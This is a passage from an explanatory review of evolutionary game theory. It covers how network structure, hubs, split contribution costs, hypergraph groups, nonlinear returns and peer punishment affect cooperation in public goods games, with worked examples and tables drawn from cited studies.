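Wang and Su call the return on one's own contribution "self-reciprocity", and note that when r exceeds G the situation "may not even constitute a social dilemma". But they argue that this return isn't enough for copying to favour cooperation, since copying never does so on a complete graph, even when r exceeds the size of the population. Players who copy can respond to the return on their own contributions only when there are separate groups. Wang and Su conclude that evolution can also hinder cooperation that rational individuals would choose.

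That reply is correct, but it changes what many of the thresholds mean. On the star, the field networks and most networks under pairwise comparison, r* marks the point where copying starts to favour contributing, which self-interest already does. The reply also weakens the comparison with donation games, in which the giver gets nothing back from giving, so a dilemma always remains. The stronger evidence that networks can overcome free riding comes from regular networks under death-birth updating and from joined stars.

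### Why clustering helps in one model and hurts in another

Wang and Su found that triangles lower r* under death-birth updating, but Peña and colleagues found that highly clustered lattices were worse for cooperation than a well-mixed population. The two studies used different groups and different games.

With overlapping groups and death-birth copying, a player's group-mates and rivals are both up to two steps away, so a rival can be four steps from the player's group-mates. On regular networks, triangles have no effect on the average meeting time over one, two or three steps, but they lengthen it over four. A cooperator's group-mates then resemble the cooperator more than they resemble the rival, which raises Υ. Under pairwise comparison, rivals are only one step apart, so a rival is at most three steps from the player's group-mates and triangles have no effect.

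Peña and colleagues gave each player a single group of immediate neighbours. The comparison then covers at most three steps, even under death-birth. In a linear game with these groups, r* would be G/2 on any large regular network that looks the same from every position, with or without triangles. With these smaller groups, clustering therefore no longer helps cooperation, but it does not harm it either.

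The harm comes from the volunteer's dilemma, in which volunteers who cluster duplicate one another's work. The outcome depends on the weight of groups in which everyone cooperates. The threshold is 1/ς_(G−1), so a lattice that needs a higher b/c than a well-mixed population must give these groups less weight than random mixing does. Peña and colleagues attribute their formula's failure on lattices to loops, which pair approximation leaves out.

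### The limits of weak selection

The exact method is hard to compute for large networks. A network of N players has about N² pairs, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a population of about a thousand exceeds a laptop's memory. The largest population they found analysed this way in the literature had about 5,000 players, whereas a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. The linear public goods game requires meeting times only for pairs, while nonlinear games can require them for three or more players at once. The linear calculation also extends to links of different strengths, and *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) analyses players who invest more in groups with those they interact with more often.

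Wang and Su tested how well the thresholds hold when payoffs matter more, using random and scale-free networks of 100 players under pairwise comparison. The predicted r* remained accurate at a selection strength of 0.1. At 0.25 it was modestly off on one network, but cooperation still needed a lower r on the random networks than on the scale-free ones.

Much stronger selection can change the conclusion. For groups of five on a large square lattice, r* is 5 under pairwise comparison, but in the simulations described earlier, cooperators survived at r values as low as 3.74 when the selection strength was 2. Large clusters with stable borders protected cooperators in those simulations, and such clusters do not form when payoffs barely influence copying.

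## Networks in which some players have many more neighbours

On a lattice, all players have the same number of neighbours. In a scale-free network, most players have only a few, while a handful of hubs have dozens and so belong to dozens of groups. In 2008, Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that such networks help cooperators, especially if each cooperator has a fixed total to divide among its groups instead of contributing the same amount to every group. The effect comes from the hubs, which can earn far more than anyone else and have many neighbours who can copy them. The hubs also keep much of the gain. The effect weakens or disappears when players compare average instead of total payoffs, or when they barely respond to payoffs.

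### Two ways of paying

A player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups. If the cost is fixed per group, a cooperator contributes c to each group, or (k + 1)c in total. If the cost is fixed per player, a cooperator contributes c in total, with c/(k + 1) going to each group. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco compare the second case to a charity event where a celebrity makes a donation and the public copies the act of giving but gives much smaller amounts.

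The simulations in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action* (Pacheco, 2009) used networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, and half the players cooperated at the start. In each update, a player compared total payoffs with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. The simulations ran for a million generations.

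Stekas (2011), in *Emergence of Altruism is Public Goods Games*, reproduces the results, which use the ratio of r to the average group size of five. With a fixed cost per group, cooperators became the majority at a ratio of about 0.7 (r = 3.5) on regular networks and 0.6 (r = 3) on scale-free ones. In a well-mixed population, they take over only above 1. Splitting a fixed total cost across each player's groups makes no real difference on a regular network, because it divides everyone's payoff by five. On scale-free networks, it greatly increased cooperation, and cooperators became the majority at ratios below 0.6.

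Each new player in such a network forms two links, so almost every group has at least three members. At r = 3, players therefore still get back no more from their own contribution than they put in, and usually less. This means the low thresholds can't be explained merely by contributing having become profitable.

### A hub with nine leaves

A star with one hub and nine leaves shows the effect of splitting the cost. The hub belongs to ten groups: its own group of ten and nine groups of two. Each leaf belongs to two groups. Let c = 1 and r = 2, so that both the hub and the leaves would earn more by defecting. Suppose that the hub and one leaf cooperate.

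| | Fixed cost per group | Fixed cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Hub pays in total | 10 | 1 |
| Cooperating leaf pays in total | 2 | 1 |
| Hub's payoff | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Cooperating leaf's payoff | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| Each defecting leaf's payoff | 1.40 | 0.22 |

When players contribute a fixed amount to each group, the defecting leaves earn the most, and the hub is likely to copy one of them. When players divide a fixed sum among their groups, the hub earns the most, and the defecting leaves are likely to copy it. The hub needs three cooperating leaves to earn more than the defecting leaves under the first rule, but only one under the second.

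This happens because splitting makes contributions unequal. The hub puts 0.1 into the pot it shares with a cooperating leaf, and the leaf puts in 0.5. They divide the proceeds equally, so the leaf subsidises the hub. The cooperating leaf earns the least of all, but this matters little because no other leaf compares itself with it.

### Why a defecting hub loses its income

The hub's payoff depends mainly on how many leaves cooperate:

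| Cooperating leaves | Hub cooperates, cost per group | Hub defects, cost per group | Hub cooperates, cost per player | Hub defects, cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 5.32 | 5.40 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |

In every row, the hub earns more by defecting. But the leaves copy the hub, so the number of cooperating leaves changes. When players pay per group, a defecting hub with nine cooperating leaves starts on 10.8, but earns 3.6 once six leaves have copied it and nothing once all nine have. A cooperating hub that starts with three cooperating leaves earns 2.8, which is more than any leaf, and its income rises towards 10 as the others copy it.

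A lone defecting hub would then remain a defector, because it would have no cooperators left to copy. In a scale-free network, however, hubs usually have links to other well-connected players. If the defecting hub, with its low payoff, compares itself with a cooperating hub whose leaves still cooperate, it will probably switch to cooperation, and its own leaves will follow. Pacheco calls defectors "victims of their own success". In the simulations, the players with the most neighbours quickly became cooperators.

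A cooperating hub can even spread cooperation from a position where everyone else defects. Let Z be the number of groups the hub belongs to, and g the size of the group that each of its neighbours hosts. Pacheco's condition for the hub to earn more than its neighbours is

r > g/(1 − 2/Z).

With Z = 5 and g = 5, this gives 8.33, the same as for a lone cooperator on the square lattice. For a hub in 100 groups it gives 5.10, or 3.06 if the neighbours host groups of only three. Splitting the cost makes no difference here, because with only one contributor it divides every payoff by the same number. It helps the hub only once some of its neighbours cooperate too.

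Pinheiro and colleagues found the same pattern in two-player games, again with 1,000 players and four neighbours on average. On scale-free networks, cooperators tended to spread only once they made up a large enough share of the population if players paid per game, but at almost any share if players split a fixed sum. The difference was greatest when players had many neighbours, where cooperation survived only on scale-free networks with a split cost. Splitting helped only moderately on networks that grew without a preference for well-connected players and so had smaller hubs.

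### Average payoffs and the cost of links

Hubs earn a lot largely because they take part in many games. If players compare average payoffs per group instead of totals, most of this advantage disappears. In the star with r = 2 and a fixed cost per group, when eight of the nine leaves cooperate, a cooperating hub averages 0.88 per group and the defecting leaf averages 1.4. The hub never overtakes a defecting leaf, however many leaves cooperate. If each player instead splits one fixed cost across their groups, the hub overtakes a defecting leaf once seven leaves cooperate, whereas one is enough when players compare totals.

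On Wang and Su's joined stars, cooperation can succeed under death-birth copying even when players compare averages, though it needs a higher r than when they compare totals. Which measure is more realistic depends on what players can observe. A neighbour's wealth reflects total income, but someone deciding whether contributing is worthwhile might allow for how many groups the neighbour belongs to.

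Total payoffs also favour hubs because links in the model cost nothing to maintain. Suppose each link costs both of its players an amount h. The hub has nine links and a leaf has one. With three cooperating leaves and a fixed cost per group, the hub leads a defecting leaf by 2.8 to 1.8, so any h above 0.125 removes the lead. With eight cooperating leaves, the threshold is 0.75. If cooperators instead split one fixed cost across their groups, the first threshold rises to about 0.16 but the second falls to about 0.48. Link costs therefore threaten the hub's lead most early on, before it has won over many of its neighbours.

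### How players copy

The hub must also keep its strategy long enough for the leaves to copy it. Under pairwise comparison with a selection strength of 1, a cooperating hub that earns 8.8 copies a defecting leaf that earns 2.8 about once in 400 comparisons. With a selection strength of 0.01, the hub's higher income makes little difference, and it copies the leaf 48.5% of the time.

This may be why results under weak selection are much less favourable to cooperators. In Wang and Su's calculations, for example, moderate inequality in the number of neighbours helped cooperators most, and even that helped only slightly.

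In *Evolution of cooperation and network structure*, Li (2010) simulated 100 players under death-birth copying with a fixed cost per group. At a selection strength of 0.01, redirecting links at random made a lone cooperator less likely to take over, so regular networks did best. At 0.1, small-world and random networks did better than regular ones. Splitting the cost did not help cooperators on small-world networks under weak selection, but it did on scale-free networks after Li strengthened selection to make up for the smaller payments. Large hubs therefore seem to matter more for this effect than small differences in degree.

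Under death-birth copying, a hub's income doesn't matter on a single star, because only the leaves compete with one another. It matters only if the hub is linked to another hub. Under pairwise comparison, a hub's income matters even on a single star.

Players who choose their best reply would ignore the hub's success altogether and defect at r = 2. (Experiments on scale-free networks test whether people behave more like the copiers in these models.)

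### Who keeps the gains

If everyone on the star cooperates at r = 2 with a fixed cost per group, the hub earns 10 and each leaf earns 2, which is 1 per group for every player. If each player instead divides a fixed total cost among its groups, the hub earns 5.32 and each leaf 0.52, so the hub receives 53% of the ten players' total income. With the cost still divided this way but r = 1.2, the hub earns 2.79 and each leaf loses 0.09. Universal cooperation then raises total income but makes all nine leaves worse off than universal defection would. This can't happen with a fixed cost per group, where full cooperation gives every player the same positive return from each group.

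McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, showed that evolution can even favour giving that lowers total welfare. Their players give to their neighbours and get no share of their own gifts. In the case closest to a split contribution, a giver gives up c and divides a benefit b equally among all neighbours. Giving raises total welfare only if b exceeds c, whereas contributing in the public goods game raises it whenever r exceeds 1. They count giving as favoured if a lone giver is more likely to take over a population than a lone non-giver.

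Their most extreme example is a star of 500 players under pairwise comparison, with c = 1 and b = 0.1. If everyone gives, the hub receives 0.1 from each of 499 leaves and ends with 48.9. Each leaf gives up 1 and gets almost nothing, so the population as a whole loses 450. If new givers and non-givers appear only rarely, the population still spends up to about 64% of its time with everyone giving, depending on the selection strength.

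Such wasteful giving can persist because selection opposes the first non-giver among givers far more strongly than the first giver among non-givers. The first giver on a leaf loses only 1, and chance may spread giving to the hub and from there to some of the leaves. Once 11 leaves give, a giving hub earns more than anyone else, and selection starts to spread giving. A lone non-giver among givers has to displace a hub that earns nearly 50 more than it does before it can spread, although non-givers spread quickly if they ever take over the hub.

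The pattern seen on the star also appears on other networks. McAvoy and colleagues generated a million networks of 100 players by preferential attachment, the process that produces scale-free networks. Under pairwise comparison, the benefit-to-cost ratio at which evolution favoured split giving was often below 1. At that ratio, most players were worse off when everyone gave than when nobody did. When givers instead paid c for each neighbour and each neighbour received b in full, the critical ratio was always above 1 and nobody ended up worse off.

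The study also used a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, where players compared themselves with all their neighbours and could keep their own strategy.

| What a giver pays and provides | b/c above which evolution favours giving | Who is worse off at that point if everyone gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pays c per neighbour, each of whom receives b | 7.21 | Nobody |
| Pays c in total and divides b among the neighbours | 2.57 | 75 of the 379 |
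| Pays c in total, and every neighbour receives b | 0.85 | Scientists with only one co-author |

With split giving, everyone benefits only if b/c is at least 34. When b/c is between 2.57 and 34, evolution favours giving even though it leaves some members worse off. Letting players meet repeatedly and reciprocate makes giving easier to establish, including giving that harms the poorest, so it does not solve this problem.

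Payoffs can also become concentrated when players choose where to contribute. In the 2016 simulations in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, cooperators on scale-free networks contributed more to groups that had given them high payoffs. The resulting payoffs followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few players earn far more than the rest. Meng (2025), in *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, found that cooperation tends to be easiest to establish when players give to selected neighbours instead of all of them.

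Choosing how to divide the proceeds involves a similar conflict, because a rule can encourage cooperation by concentrating wealth. Penn Today's *Cooperation has a downside* describes a 2026 analysis by Joshua Plotkin and colleagues, which found that cooperation tends to benefit the well-connected.

Redistribution can protect the leaves, but it makes giving harder to establish. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, a share θ of each giver's benefit goes into a pool for the whole population, and the rest is divided among the giver's neighbours. On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves gain from universal giving only if θ is at least about one half. But the pool multiplies the critical benefit-to-cost ratio by 1/(1 − θ), so a share of one half doubles it. Having the hubs give more has a similar drawback. If they return to each neighbour as much as that neighbour gave them, everyone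 can gain, but the hubs lose the high incomes that led others to copy them.

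## Groups recorded directly: bipartite graphs and hypergraphs

Most of the models so far start from links between pairs of players and infer the groups, usually by putting each player in a group with all their neighbours. But quite different groups can produce the same links. Suppose three researchers write one paper together, while another three write three papers, one for each pair. In a network of co-authors, both trios form a triangle. If r = 2.5 and a cooperator contributes one unit to every group, each researcher faces the following:

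| | One joint paper | Three papers by pairs | Groups inferred from the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | One of three | Three of two | The same group of three, three times |
| Units each cooperator pays | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return on each unit | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Payoff if all contribute | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Contributing is a sacrifice in the joint paper and profitable in the papers by pairs, but the triangle is the same in both cases.

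Inferring groups can also produce groups that never existed. Suppose a researcher has written one paper with two colleagues and another with two different colleagues. The researcher then has four neighbours, so the usual rule puts all five people in one group. It also counts each real paper twice.

A bipartite graph avoids these problems by having two kinds of node, one for players and one for groups, with a link wherever a player belongs to a group. A hypergraph holds the same information but represents each group as a single hyperedge that joins all its members. Linking every two players who share a group turns either one into an ordinary network, called its projection. On a hypergraph, k is the number of groups a player belongs to.

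### Real papers and inferred groups

Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, measured the difference using data on 13,861 physicists and their 19,465 papers. In one version of the game, each paper was a group, and in the other, each physicist formed a group with all their co-authors. Players copied their co-authors in both versions, so only the groups differed. The simulations covered three copying rules, each with a fixed cost per group and with a fixed cost per player. In all six combinations, cooperation started at a lower r when the groups were papers.

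Much of this gain probably comes from group size. The papers had 2.76 authors on average, but the average physicist had 6.44 co-authors, so the inferred groups had 7.44 members on average. Groups 2.7 times as large would need a much higher r even if they formed at random, and Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues acknowledge that this contributes. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, they built artificial collaboration networks of 5,000 players in which every group had three, five or seven members. With a fixed cost per group, two of the three copying rules led to widespread cooperation only when r was above the group size, as in a well-mixed population.

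With a fixed cost per player, cooperation sometimes spread on the real papers even when r was below 1. Physicists with many papers put very little into each one and gained mainly from their co-authors' contributions, and others copied them because their total payoffs were high. But when r is below 1, cooperation makes the population poorer.

### Belonging to many groups or to large ones

When groups consist of neighbours, a player with many neighbours belongs to many groups and also hosts a large one. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, separated the number of groups per player from group size by giving every group the same size, between three and five. The number of groups per player was either fairly even or scale-free, with a few players in very many groups.

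With a fixed cost per group, cooperation started at about r/G = 0.5 in both cases, then rose faster where membership was more even. The advantage of scale-free networks described earlier therefore depended on unequal group sizes as well as on hubs. A likely reason is that r/G, when calculated from the average group size, understates the return in small groups. If the average is five and r = 3, r/G is 0.6, but a contributor in a group of three gets back the whole contribution. When every group has five members, each contributor gets back only 60%.

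When players split a fixed cost across their groups, cooperation still started at a lower r/G with scale-free membership (about 0.2) than with even membership (0.5). This fits the earlier star example, where the hub gained because it contributed so little to each pot.

Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, independently varied inequality in the number of groups per player and in group size, and reached a more favourable conclusion about hubs. Unequal numbers of groups per player raised cooperation under both cost rules. Unequal group sizes raised it when r was low and reduced it when r was high. The two studies used different baselines, which may explain the disagreement. Peña and Rochat compared hubs with players who all belonged to the same number of groups, and their players were more likely to copy people with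 whom they shared several groups or small groups.

In the usual model, players share groups with people two steps away but copy only their immediate neighbours. When Peña and Rochat let players copy anyone they played with, cooperation rose slightly on a ring, but scale-free networks lost essentially all their advantage.

The star shows why. In the earlier example with a split cost, a cooperating leaf earned less than a defecting one. This mattered little when leaves compared themselves only with the hub. But all the leaves belong to the hub's group, so if they copy group-mates, cooperating leaves will tend to copy defecting ones.

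Overlap between groups, on the other hand, helped cooperators. Peña and Rochat compared four arrangements in which every player belonged to five groups of five:

| Arrangement | Different group-mates per player |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods on a ring | 8 |
| Neighbourhoods on a square lattice | 12 |
| Neighbourhoods on a random network | about 16 |
| Groups drawn at random | about 20 |

Arrangements with more overlap produced at least as much cooperation as the others at every r tested. When groups overlap, cooperators meet the same few people repeatedly, so clusters of cooperators have fewer contacts with defectors outside them.

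### When a hypergraph behaves like a well-mixed population

Randomly drawn groups overlap very little, so they are a useful baseline. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, simulated 1,000 players in random groups of two to five. To update its strategy, a player picked one of its groups and compared its own average payoff per game with that of the group's highest earner. As the number of groups grew, the threshold for cooperation approached r = G, the well-mixed value.

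Cooperation started below r = G when players belonged to only about seven groups each, roughly the minimum needed to connect everybody. Sparse hypergraphs have regions with few connections to the rest, where cooperators can survive away from most defectors. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez used only three to five groups per player in their simulations with groups of fixed size, which may be why cooperation started at half the well-mixed value.

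Hubs connected the isolated regions, which removed this protection and pushed the threshold back towards r = G. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues showed that the well-mixed equation applies when the number of groups a player belongs to is unrelated to the number their group-mates belong to. Their result that hubs hinder cooperation also depends on averaging payoffs, which weakens hubs, as it did on the star. Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, instead expect the benefit of structure to grow with group size when some players belong to more groups than others.

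The baseline also covers groups of different sizes. If a share p_G of a player's groups have G members and r is the same in all of them, the threshold is

r* = 1/(sum of p_G/G over all group sizes).

If half of a player's groups are pairs and half have five members, this threshold is 2.86, the harmonic mean of the group sizes. Contributing starts to benefit the contributor at the same point, so in this baseline copying favours cooperation only when contributing is also in the player's own interest.

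Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the same equation to 577,886 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society to estimate how the return on teamwork depends on team size. The estimated return per author peaked at three authors in *Physical Review Letters* and five in *Physical Review Applied*. But they assumed that researchers join teams of each size in proportion to the return. The peak is therefore the team size in which authors most often published, and it is evidence about returns only if that assumption holds.

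### The hyperedge approximation

The pair approximation used earlier tracks how often neighbours share a strategy. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) extended it to whole groups in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*. In their model, every player belongs to k groups of size G. Strategies spread by the death-birth rule, in which a player's group-mates compete to pass on their strategies to that player. Those who share more groups with the player have a proportionally better chance.

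For cooperators and defectors separately, the method tracks the probability that a group contains each possible number of other cooperators. As in pair approximation, these probabilities settle quickly under weak selection. For groups of three in a population where half the players cooperate, they settle at:

| Cooperators among a cooperator's two group-mates | k = 2 | k = 10 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
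| 0 | 12.5% | 24% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 29% | 25% |

A defector's chances are the same with cooperators and defectors swapped. With k = 2, a cooperator therefore has an average of 1.5 cooperating group-mates per group, and a defector has 0.5. In general, a cooperator has 1/(k − 1) more cooperating group-mates per group than a defector, or one more in total across a player's k − 1 other groups.

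In a group donation game, a cooperator pays c once per group and gives b to each of the other members. Compared with a competing defector, a cooperator receives one extra b in total but pays c in each of its k groups, so the condition is again b/c > k, whatever the group size.

The threshold for the linear public goods game follows directly. As shown earlier, a contribution gives each group-mate rc/G at a net cost of c − rc/G. Substituting these for b and c gives

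(r/G)/(1 − r/G) > k,

and so

r* = Gk/(k + 1).

If each player belongs to two groups of three, r* = 3 × 2/3 = 2, compared with 3 in a large well-mixed population. Each unit then returns only 0.67 to its contributor, so the dilemma is still there. The structure lowers the threshold by a fraction 1/(k + 1), which soon becomes small:

| Groups per player | r*, groups of two | r*, groups of three | Reduction |
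|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.73 | 9% |
| 50 | 1.96 | 2.94 | 2% |

For five groups of five, the formula gives an r* of 4.17, compared with 3.57 for the overlapping neighbourhoods on a square lattice. The approximation assumes that groups rarely overlap, and players on the lattice copy only their immediate neighbours. Peña and Rochat's experiments suggest that both differences matter.

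Lin and colleagues obtained the same formula for any group size and showed how much it depends on where players look for someone to copy. With two groups of three per player, r* is

- 3 if players choose among members of only one of their groups,
- 2 if they choose among all their group-mates,
- 1.8 if they choose between one person from each group.

A cooperator and a defector from the same group share its pot, so the cooperator's contribution to that pot gives it no advantage over the defector. The cooperator's other groups hold k − 1 contributions of its own and one from an extra cooperator, or k units in all. It has also contributed k units in total, so it earns more than the defector only if r exceeds G. When the two come from different groups, they usually don't share a pot, so the cooperator's remaining contribution also gives it an advantage.

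Sheng and colleagues checked the approximation with two million simulation runs per estimate, and the thresholds agreed. For the linear game, *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) gives analytical conditions for hypergraphs of any shape under several copying rules. For nonlinear games with N players in groups of G, exact methods have to solve for about N^(G+1) unknowns, according to Sheng and colleagues. That is 100 million for 100 players in groups of three, and they consider groups of four or more infeasible.

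### Nonlinear returns and sudden jumps

Hypergraph studies often combine real groups with synergy or discounting, which makes it harder to tell what causes the results. Sheng and colleagues' formula for groups of three allows a direct comparison. In the next table, each contribution is worth w times the one before it, and r is the value of the first contribution divided by its cost.

| w | r*, two groups per player | r*, ten groups per player | r*, very many groups per player |
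|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (discounting) | 3.22 | 3.93 | 4.24 |
| 1 (linear) | 2.00 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 (synergy) | 1.32 | 1.95 | 2.18 |

Structure varies along each row of the table, and the payoffs vary down each column. With ten groups per player, synergy lowers the threshold by 0.77, whereas structure lowers the linear threshold by only 0.27.

Structure can also work against cooperation in nonlinear games. Lin and colleagues studied the snowdrift game on regular hypergraphs. They found that cooperators needed a higher benefit than in an unstructured population when players took most of their information from one group, and a lower benefit when players consulted more groups.

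The best-known sudden jump in cooperation comes mainly from the payoffs. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, mixed two-player prisoner's dilemmas with three-player games. Mutual cooperation earned 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5, whatever the group size. When exactly one of the other two players cooperated, a case possible only in the three-player game, cooperating earned up to 2.5 more than defecting.

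At that value, cooperators always died out if fewer than a third of the games had three players. Just above a third, a second stable outcome appeared, in which about half the population cooperated. When half the games had three players, cooperation settled at 79% if it started above 21%, and otherwise disappeared. Simulations on random hypergraphs of 1,000 players matched the equation for a well-mixed population, so the jump doesn't require a network. The jump has the same cause as the tipping point in the threshold game described earlier, which is that cooperating gives a higher payoff when the right number of others cooperate.

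The size of that payoff also matters. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) require that players in a social dilemma never lose when a group-mate switches to cooperation. With the payoffs above, this requirement limits the gain from cooperating in the mixed case to 1, not 2.5. Under Civilini and colleagues' formula, the jump then occurs when two thirds of the games have three players, instead of one third. If the gain is below 0.5, there is no jump even when every game has three players.

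In another test, Sadekar and colleagues varied how often players who met in a pair also met in a group of three, without changing the payoffs or the number of games. Each of the 1,500 players was in four two-player games and two three-player games, and could cooperate in one kind while defecting in the other. The researchers concluded that nesting pairs inside larger groups can raise cooperation.

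*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) studies public goods games with synergy or discounting. When all groups have the same size, cooperation rises smoothly with r under discounting and jumps under synergy, as described earlier. When group sizes differ, one population can have both a stable mixture and a tipping point, provided that one size has discounting and the other synergy.

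For example, suppose three quarters of the games are between pairs, where a second contribution is worth half the first. The rest are in groups of three, where each contribution is worth 1.9 times the one before. At r = 2.2, Llabrés and colleagues' equation gives a stable mixture with 13% cooperators and a tipping point at 42%, above which everyone ends up cooperating. This is again an effect of payoffs, since the equation describes a well-mixed population.

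They then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs where each player belonged, on average, to six pairs and two groups of three. Synergy in the larger groups was weaker than before (w = 1.5), so cooperation in a well-mixed population would rise smoothly from zero at r = 2.18 to 100% at r = 2.67. When all players belonged to the same number of groups, the simulations closely matched this prediction. Llabrés and colleagues attribute the match to pairwise comparison, the rule under which regular networks gave no advantage in the linear game.

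On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation spread at lower values of r and sometimes jumped. The payoffs were the same, so these differences must arise because some players belonged to more groups than others. Players compared total payoffs, which probably explains why hubs helped cooperation here but not in Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues' simulations, where players compared average payoffs.

The cooperators' starting positions also mattered. When only 5% of players cooperated at first, cooperation took over at a much lower r if those players were the hubs, but needed a higher r than the well-mixed prediction if they were the players in the fewest groups. Starting with cooperators at the hubs helped most when the players with the most two-player games also had the most three-player games.

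## Peer punishment among neighbours and the second-order free rider

Peer punishment lets players pay to fine the defectors in their groups, so contributors can act against a particular free rider, which network structure alone does not allow. The fines make defecting less profitable, but they also create a second way to free ride, which is to contribute to the pot and leave the punishing to others. Players who do this undermine punishment in a well-mixed population, but on a lattice punishers can often survive against them and even replace them. The fine this requires differs greatly between models.

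### Adding punishers to the game

A punisher contributes to the pot like any other cooperator and then pays γ for every defector in the group. Each defector loses a fine β for every punisher in the group, and nobody receives the money. If a group contains n_C plain cooperators, n_P punishers and n_D defectors, and each contribution is one unit, the payoffs are

plain cooperator: r(n_C + n_P)/G − 1

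punisher: r(n_C + n_P)/G − 1 − γn_D

defector: r(n_C + n_P)/G − βn_P

With five players and r = 3, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 0.4, so a player who maximises that payoff will contribute if the fines for defecting total more than 0.4. Players who copy their group-mates need larger fines to deter them, because before fines a defector earns one unit more than cooperators in the same group who do not punish.

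| Punishers in the group | Defecting stops paying if β is above | Defector earns less than a plain cooperator in the group if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.10 | – |

A single punisher with a fine just above 0.4 could deter all four other members from free riding if they calculated their payoffs. The punisher would lose 4γ by fining all four, but would lose nothing by maintaining the threat once they contribute.

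### The second-order free rider

Olson argued that members of a large group contribute only if someone coerces them or offers them a private reward. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that supplying such incentives is itself collective action. When a penalty brings in another contributor, the whole group gains, no matter who imposed the penalty. She also observed that rewarding cooperators takes more resources as more people cooperate, while punishing free riders takes fewer.

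Price et al. (2002), who credit Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 work among other sources, conclude that evolution should favour second-order free riders over punishers. Suppose a group contains three punishers, one plain cooperator and one defector, with r = 3, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2. Punishment makes defection the worst choice, with a payoff of 0.9, but the plain cooperator earns 1.4 and each punisher only 1.2, because the punishers alone bear the cost of punishing.

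In a large well-mixed population, all players meet the same mix of group-mates, so plain cooperators earn more than punishers as long as any defectors remain. With a fine of 0.5, defectors earn less than plain cooperators only while punishers make up more than 20% of the population. If plain cooperators displace enough punishers to bring them below this share before the defectors are gone, the defectors recover and take over.

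If the defectors die out first, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, and only chance changes their shares. The punishers' share can then fall below 20%, and punishers lose money on each new defector while plain cooperators lose nothing. Once defectors have taken over, punishers cannot easily return. A lone punisher in a group of defectors loses 0.4 on the contribution and 0.8 on punishing, while almost all defectors in the population escape a fine. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, list these as the two main difficulties of costly punishment: rare punishers can hardly invade, and plain cooperators often eliminate established ones.

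### Separate fronts on a lattice

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, simulated punishment on a square lattice where each player belonged to five overlapping groups of five. Players updated their strategies by pairwise comparison of total payoffs with a neighbour, with noise K = 0.5. The population began with equal numbers of plain cooperators, plain defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish other defectors.

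In one run at r = 4.4, defectors were in the majority after 10 rounds. By round 100, plain cooperators were the most common type and the punishing defectors had almost disappeared. By round 500, plain cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors between them. The defectors then displaced the plain cooperators but lost ground to the punishers. By round 2,000, only punishers and a small minority of defectors remained.

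The separation starts by chance. After the defectors' early gains, contributors survive only on small islands. Inside an island there are no defectors to punish, so plain cooperators and punishers earn the same, and random copying soon leaves most islands with only one of the two types. From then on, each type competes with the defectors separately.

In the earlier calculation for a straight border, the player on the contributors' side meets seven defectors, counting each once for every shared group, and the defector opposite meets seven contributors. If the contributors punish, the border punisher loses 7γ in costs and the defector loses 7β in fines, so punishing improves the punisher's position relative to the defector whenever the fine exceeds the cost. The table below gives the value of r above which a contributor earns more than an adjacent defector, with a fine of 0.2 and a cost of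 0.1.

| Arrangement | Plain cooperators | Punishers |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor among defectors | 8.33 | 11.0 |
| Corner of a block of nine contributors | 3.13 | 3.25 |
| Straight border | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Step in a border | 5 | 4 |
| Contributor next to a lone defector | 8.33 | 2.0 |

Punishing hurts isolated players but greatly helps established clusters, where a lone defector pays 20 fines. This may also explain why a fine no larger than the cost of punishing was enough in the run at r = 4.4. When the fine equals the cost, the two cancel out at a straight border, but punishers still gain wherever contributors surround defectors.

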